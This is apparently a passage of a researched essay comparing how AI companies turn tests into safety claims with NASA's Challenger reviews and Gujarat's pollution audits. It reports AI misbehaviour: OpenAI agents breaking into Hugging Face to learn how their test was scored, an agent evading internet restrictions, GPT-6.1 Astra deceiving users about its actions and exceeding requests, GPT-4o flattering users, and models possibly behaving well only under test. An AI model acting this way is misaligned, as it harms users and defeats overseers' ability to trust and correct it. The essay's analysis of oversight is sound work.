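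These experiments are useful because they separate power from the greater experience, different information and budget to defend that come with a senior job in a real organisation. But remembering a moment of power in a laboratory is very different from running a space centre, and the sums at stake were small. The studies make it plausible that promotion itself raises confidence, but they give little reason to think it explains much of the difference in confidence between a manager and an engineer at NASA.

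### What a leader should conclude from silence

Aldrich heard nothing about the seals on the night before the launch. A simple model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much silence should reassure someone in that position.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that testing finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the testers tell a leader directly that they found nothing, the leader should lower the estimate to about 4.8%. Out of 100 such systems, testing would find nothing in 84, of which 80 are sound and 4 have a flaw that it missed.

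If three layers of management sit between the testers and the leader, and each passes on bad news 70% of the time, the chance that a warning gets through all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Of the 20 flawed systems in 100, testing finds 16, but warnings about only five or six reach the leader. That leaves 80 sound systems and about 14.5 flawed ones, so a system the leader hears nothing about has about a 15.4% chance of being flawed. A leader who assumes every warning gets through will still put that chance at 4.8%.

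Nobody in this example has lied, and each manager passes on most of the bad news. Yet the leader, having heard none, arrives at an estimate less than a third of the correct figure, which is barely below the original 20%. With one layer of management, the correct figure would be 9.9%. With six, it would be 18.5%, and the leader would learn almost nothing from the absence of bad news.

In the model, each manager decides independently whether to pass a warning on. But managers who share beliefs will tend to stop the same warnings. In the extreme case, any warning that gets past the first manager gets past all of them, so three layers stop no more warnings than one. The first manager's judgement is then very important, as it was when Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich. The model also treats every warning as either delivered or lost, but the one Lucas received had been weakened into a worry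 that other people had already resolved.

### When leaders are right to discount a warning

The model omits false alarms, so it understates how useful managers can be. Real testers raise many concerns that turn out not to matter. Suppose they also raise an alarm about 40% of sound systems. Then only one alarm in three is genuine, and a leader who heard them all would be right to doubt each one. If each of the three layers of managers passes on 90% of genuine alarms and 30% of false ones, about 93% of the alarms that reach the leader will be genuine, but 27% of the genuine alarms will be lost. If the managers can't tell the two kinds apart and each layer passes on 70% of all alarms, an alarm that reaches the leader is no more reliable than before, and about two-thirds of the genuine ones are lost.

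NASA had many concerns to sort through. By the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle had more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it. If managers had stopped for each one, the shuttle would never have flown, and NASA would have failed at its job. Vaughan notes that NASA did halt flights for faults that everyone recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Leaders may also know things that a specialist does not, including how the same part behaved elsewhere and how a delay will affect other missions. Boisjoly told the commission that managers had every right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves.

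Mulloy and Hardy could not reasonably treat Thiokol's warning as routine. Boisjoly and Lund both said that the contractor's normal role was to argue that its boosters were ready. Thiokol also had a commercial reason to support the launch, so its objection was unusually strong evidence. Hardy partly recognised this when he refused to launch over Thiokol's objection. But he had also just told Thiokol that he was appalled by it, and the company withdrew the objection half an hour later.

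## How does a test result become a safety claim at an AI company?

NASA held formal reviews before every shuttle launch, but doubts about the booster seals still did not reach its top officials. The leading AI companies also have formal rules for passing test results to senior decision-makers, which they publish in their safety frameworks. Readers can look up who handles a result at each step, but not what those people say to one another in private.

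### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

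Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI chooses a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Testers should use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around its refusals.

The results go into a report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as an attack exercise by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate, who decides. A board committee oversees the process.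 When OpenAI releases the model, it publishes the main results in a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks.

OpenAI made part of this process public with Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. In August the company announced that early test results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release. On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to meet the Critical threshold.

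In this case, OpenAI acted on an ambiguous result and told the public that it was ambiguous. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite rule on the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters were not ready.

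OpenAI had been less careful with another model, an unreleased one that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is an admission of overconfidence, but it isn't evidence of a gap between testers and leaders, because the testers may have underestimated the model too.

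On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it still used the framework to classify Astra two weeks later. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says there that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the 2025 rules, the SAG reviews every deployment that the framework covers, so the rules would be looser if this review became optional.

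### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and write the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development and release.

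Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, normally receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

Two of these rules address the problem of people passing on a conclusion without the evidence. The executives receive their colleagues' objections along with the finished report. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, so a tester whose doubts were left out has a chance to notice.

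Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and lower "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In the February 2025 version, plans for responding to an alert go to company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. In September 2025, a revision extended the company's safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models by its own staff.

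OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and appoints, for one-year terms, the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that advises it. The leadership can also decide without waiting for the SAG. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, recommended ending the leadership's power to override the SAG.

### Where uncertainty can disappear

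OpenAI accepts that testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Yet if a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action, treating the lower bound as an upper bound. This is reasonable if the testers drew out almost all of the model's ability and the company set the indicative score well below the danger level. The margin may need to be large, since better tools sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score. A reader who sees only that the model "did not reach High" can't tell how large the margin was.

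Some thresholds have no agreed test. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. For example, a model crosses its threshold for automated research either if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

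Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the company would have to see an 81-fold gain. Researchers can estimate such a gain, at least afterwards. They would find it much harder to tell how much of it came from automation, because hiring more people and buying more computers would also speed up progress. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace such thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic argues that fixed tests would be premature while the technology is changing so fast.

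OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some judgement is necessary, because a high score may come from a faulty test and a low one from testers failing to draw out what the model can do. But two honest people can weigh the same results differently. If the company publishes its decision without its reasoning, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

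Testers also have little time. OpenAI said it relies on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies, partly because its releases have become more frequent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days with them.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

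In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's rules at the time called for stronger safeguards. The model scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to decide and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The fullest account of this survey is *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and saw the survey questions.

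The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 people chose a different answer.

Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the original question, and Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. Anthropic disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, but wrote in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought Anthropic should have written that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly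 answered.

The missing answer was probably the smallest problem. An answer of "less than 50%" could mean 1% or 49%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced an even more reassuring result than the actual one. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more danger, so the follow-up could make the result more reassuring but was very unlikely to make it less so. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, in the opposite direction.

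Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might have encouraged lower answers. It had no reason to believe that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

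Sixteen people is also a small sample. If they were typical of Anthropic's technical staff, the share of that staff who would have initially chosen a higher answer could be anywhere from 11% to 59%.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. This is a good reason to distrust the survey, but because that mistake would lead people to overrate a model, it gives little reason to think that Opus 4.6 was more capable than the staff believed.

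Even a perfect survey would have answered a narrower question than the one that mattered. Progress might become dangerously fast if AI ran every experiment, even if people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold accounts for this by covering a dramatic acceleration of progress as well as the full replacement of human researchers.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use after the release, during which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The safety claim was probably true, but Anthropic was more confident than its published evidence justified, and much of the later supporting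 evidence did not exist when the company released the model.

Mowshowitz thought the release was the right decision but that the system for making it had broken down. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

### Do published reports support their conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, had raised the same problem across the industry a year earlier in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). He argued that models often did well on tests of dangerous abilities, especially in biology and hacking, and that companies usually failed to explain why the results still showed the models were safe. He also thought that poor elicitation made the models look less capable than they were.

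The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, made a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). A company that plans to keep building more powerful models until a test result crosses a threshold assumes it will notice the danger in time and know what to do about it. The institute thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to be confident of that.

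Stein-Perlman's criticism clearly applies to the Opus 4.6 survey, but that doesn't mean the models were dangerous. The institute's objection is harder to test, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. The company failed to anticipate what one model would do at Hugging Face, but it recognised Astra's hacking ability before releasing it.

The companies' frameworks partly address these complaints. When test results are doubtful and OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it assumes the model has. Anthropic says that requiring a strong argument for safety leaves room for better tests as they appear. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments. Anthropic's approach addresses the complaint about rigid thresholds better than the one about confidence, because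 for now the company's own executives decide whether its argument is strong enough.

By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more of its reasoning. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) numbers its claims and uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to show how sure the company is of each. Anthropic gives four separate reasons to believe that its models have no undetected harmful tendencies that are severe and widespread. It considers such tendencies "unlikely" based on each of two reasons and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, and concludes that they are "very unlikely" overall.

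Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four arguments independently halved the odds of a hidden problem, together they would reduce the odds by a factor of 16. But they would provide no real reassurance if they all depended on the same mistaken assumption. A model that behaved well only when it noticed it was being tested might undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the report's limitations.

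According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". One increase followed the discovery of a gap in its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating, because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests.

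METR reviewed that part of the report with access to a private version and other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

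## Have AI leaders been more confident than their own testers?

METR could disagree with Anthropic in public because it is a separate organisation. Disagreements between a company's own testers and the executives who release its models are harder to see, and the evidence comes mostly from leaks, resignations and the companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Most of the detailed cases concern OpenAI, partly because it has published long accounts of what went wrong, so the number of cases is a poor basis for judging whether its leaders are more overconfident than their rivals.

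Leaders who release a model despite their testers' complaints may believe it is safer than the testers do, or they may agree about the risk but care more about the launch date.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three unnamed people who described these events.

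They were complaining about the process, not the model, which employees expected to pass. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough, but that this was "just not the best way to do it". In April that person had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests before the model was ready, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

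The party suggests that the leaders had made up their minds before seeing any evidence, but the fallback plan suggests otherwise, because a bad result could still have changed which version they released. Still, hurried testing is more likely to miss a flaw, so a pass should reassure people less. In the earlier example, a system had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a clean result from testing that would find the flaw 80% of the time lowered that chance to about 5%. If hurried testing would find the flaw only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%. A leader who treats the two results alike will be overconfident, even if they haven't overruled anyone.

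GPT-4o passed and went on sale in May. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, said safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said in a public safety update that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks. Their involvement is evidence of effort, but it does not show that a week was long enough for the company's own tests.

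The complaints in the Post's article were about how much time and attention safety deserved. Nobody in it claimed that the leaders thought GPT-4o was safer than the testers did. The article is therefore good evidence that the two groups had different priorities, but weak evidence that they disagreed about how safe the model was.

### An update that users liked

The next case is closer to a difference in belief. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

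Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to delay the update because of those impressions alone, and it chose to launch. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI now says that launching "was the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

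Here the testers' doubt did reach the decision-makers, who gave it less weight than the numbers. The doubt was mild, though. The testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy before the launch, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise identifies as a failing. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

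The users' approval deserved far less weight than it got. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic model is at least as likely to do well in a user trial as an honest one. A good result was therefore no evidence against sycophancy, by the same logic that Kaur applies to tests of dangerous ability. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. OpenAI thinks using these ratings in training weakened the part that had limited sycophancy.

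The testers' warning deserved a lot of weight if this was the only update they had felt was slightly off, but little if they had felt that way about all of them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Its account does not show how often testers had doubts about those updates, how many testers had doubts about this one, or who made the final decision.

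OpenAI's account describes a sincere mistake about whether the update was good for users and does not mention a deadline. A company may find a misjudgement easier to admit than haste, and Georgetown Law treats the update as premature. The explanation is still believable, because OpenAI had little to gain from a model it would have to withdraw within days. The company later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

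### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's July 2026 test. Over the following weeks, the break-in turned out to be much larger than most people had first thought.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary, and it did not say how many agents had taken part. Two days later, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that OpenAI was still trying to understand everything that had happened, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had got into accounts on other services, including four accounts during the Hugging Face incident.

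Fuller reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, where many people had imagined one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's report left out the number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. These figures may be incomplete, since OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

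OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive was also wrong. The company had said all the evidence pointed to models trying to find the answers to their test. The investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test was scored. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* partly corrects the journalist's own earlier reporting, which had repeated OpenAI's explanation.

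The July statements don't give much support to the idea that leaders were playing down bad news. OpenAI admitted a serious break-in from the start and warned that its investigation was unfinished. However, the statement about motive was too confident. OpenAI also didn't give the number of agents, perhaps because nobody had counted them yet or because it preferred not to publish the count, and only internal records from July could show which.

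The events before the break-in are better evidence of information getting lost. An internal team noticed some of the same forbidden behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents' activity had disabled one of OpenAI's internal services. Its security team made some repairs, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the significance of what the team had seen in May was "not apparent to the leaders" responsible for that response.

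Those leaders were managing the response to a security incident, and may have been several levels below the chief executive. On-call staff who had the alert in front of them made the most reassuring judgement, on 27 June. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the team in May was alarmed by what it saw. If it was not, the team had no doubts that could be lost on the way up, only an observation whose importance nobody had recognised. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. On this evidence, the leaders were too confident because they lacked information, and so were some of the people much closer to the test.

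Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some outside experts thought the problem went beyond lost information, and questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards its own framework required for large-scale use of models inside the company. In February, experts had made a similar accusation about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI had replied that its framework did not require the safeguards in that case. That earlier dispute was between outsiders and the company over what its rules meant, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI's testers believed.

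### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor in some ways, and gave up less often when a task became hard. But researchers testing it found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that Jain did not think the improvements made up for these faults.

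The case resembles the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Both models misbehaved in ways that had little to do with weapons or hacking, and both offered real improvements, but this time the testers' view prevailed. OpenAI may have kept its promise to let such problems block a launch. The testers may also have had stronger evidence, because they could point to worse results than the previous model's instead of a feeling that something was off. Both explanations may be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

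Cancelling was also a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who praised the decision, pointed out that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a very recent model to sell. The company also hoped to reuse the underlying model for later versions. And it was under heavy scrutiny. The week before, it had announced a pause in the training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Holding back the original Astra in August was probably a bigger sacrifice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed that release while it strengthened its security.

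Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If that is right, the leaders and the testers may never have disagreed. The published accounts do not describe any executive who thought GPT-6.1 Astra was ready and had to be persuaded otherwise. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will act on their testers' doubts, at least when the evidence is clear and the consequences of cancelling are bearable. It is weaker evidence of how confident they were before they saw the results.

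The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved its work on biological and hacking risks into the teams that build the systems. This puts the analysts closer to the engineering, as plenty of security organisations have done, but makes them less independent of the builders. Previously, a single named team was responsible for saying that a model had reached a critical threshold. The Next Web worries that nobody may have the authority to say so next time, though it acknowledges that something inside OpenAI stopped a release in August.

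### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including leaders, signed a letter warning of a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Leaders and staff would be unlikely to sign the same warning if the leaders were simply complacent and only their staff were worried.

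akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers were anonymous. The total later reached nearly 1,400. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Platformer and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* both confirm that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is on the list. So is Saachi Jain, who two months later explained why OpenAI was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

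Testers and executives sound much alike in the comments that some signers added. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, most recently at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Micah Carroll, who works on misbehaving models at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Zhao, who is far more senior than either, expected "unprecedented social and safety risks".

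But the people who signed the letter committed themselves to very little. It does not call on any company to slow down now, and a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements quoted by Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Employees could therefore sign without contradicting their bosses. The Decoder also noted that the signers disagreed with one another. Platformer reports a more cynical view among investors, that talk of a slowdown was a way for the leading companies to get rules that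 would protect them from competition.

People who share a fear can still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the same letter as Amodei. Coxon resigned six weeks later, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control and that "Neither company is acting responsibly." That same week Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes both of them. They seem to have been similarly afraid of the race, but Coxon left and Pachocki kept running research at a company taking part in it. They differed in their priorities, or in their judgement about whether a cautious person does more good inside a company or outside it.

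### Confidence in one release and in the whole technology

Someone can believe that this month's model is safe enough to release and still be very worried about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster and that the industry makes 50 releases. Anyone who calls a particular release safe will be right 99.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one disaster across all 50 is about 22%. If the risk grows as models improve, the later releases will account for most of the total risk.

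A leader's fears about the future of AI don't show that the leader judges individual models well. Amodei's signature has no bearing on whether Anthropic had enough evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The same caution applies to alarming statements by staff. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote while working there that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That forecast was about the technology and didn't show what Balesni thought of any particular release. The employees who complained about the testing of GPT-4o had expected the model to pass.

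### Measuring the gap

None of these cases includes a good measurement of the gap in confidence between AI leaders and their testers. Feynman, by contrast, got figures from both engineers and managers for the same shuttle. The letter is no substitute for a survey, because people had no way to answer "no" and were not asked for a probability. Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the signers made up 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading companies. The rest may have been less worried, thought the letter too weak, or never seen it. Anthropic did survey 16 employees about probabilities, but it did so to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, not to compare staff with executives.

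A company could measure the gap by asking testers and executives separately, before each release, how likely it is that the model will have to be withdrawn within a month. Their answers would show whether they differ, but it could take years to find out who was right. Suppose the testers always say 10% and the executives always say 2%. If the company makes 20 releases and withdraws one, the result favours neither group, because that outcome has a 27% chance under both forecasts. Having no withdrawals would be between five and six times as likely under the executives' forecast as under the testers', and two withdrawals would favour the testers by about as much. Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave, like those that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, would show who was right sooner, because every release provides a rate to compare with the forecasts, even if nothing goes badly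 wrong.

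## Do independent testers make safety claims more accurate?

An AI company that asked its testers for a forecast before every release would still choose those testers, pay them and decide who saw their answers. Many people therefore want outsiders to do the testing, or at least to check it. The best evidence that this can work comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where new rules made the reports of factory pollution auditors much more accurate. But the rules changed several things about the auditors' position at once, and few outside testers have all the same protections.

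### Five parts of independence

A tester's independence depends on who chooses the tester, who pays, who sees the raw results, who may publish them, and who receives the report. A firm that chooses its own tester can look for a lenient one. If it also sets the fee, it can pay too little for proper work. A tester who sees only the firm's summary can check the reasoning but not the data. If the firm can block publication, the public will read mostly favourable reports, even when every tester is honest. A tester who reports only to the programme's manager depends on that manager to pass on bad news.

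Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of credit ratings that separate some of these parts. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency and found that the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

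Both teams in the second study had the same employer, so a tester's position inside a firm can matter even when no outsider is involved. But the agencies and teams were not assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The Gujarat experiment avoids that problem by using random assignment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, and an audit team could audit at most 15 plants. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

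However, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

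Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the plants' measuring points, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

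Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the second readings fell in that range. If factories had been deliberately aiming for that range to save money, the second readings would have clustered there too.

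Across all the pollutants, the auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, but only 56% of the second readings were, so 29% of readings had been falsely reported as compliant. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20.

The new rules made auditors stricter and more accurate, and did not lead them to exaggerate pollution on average. Auditors under the old rules reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the second readings, and the new rules removed about 70% of that gap. Auditors under the new rules still made plants look slightly cleaner than they were. For soot and dust, they placed 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the second readings.

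The new rules changed how the same firms reported, rather than attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Over the whole experiment, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. They had the same skills in both kinds of plant, but the old rules gave them a reason not to use those skills.

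About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. This result is less solid than the one on false reports because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

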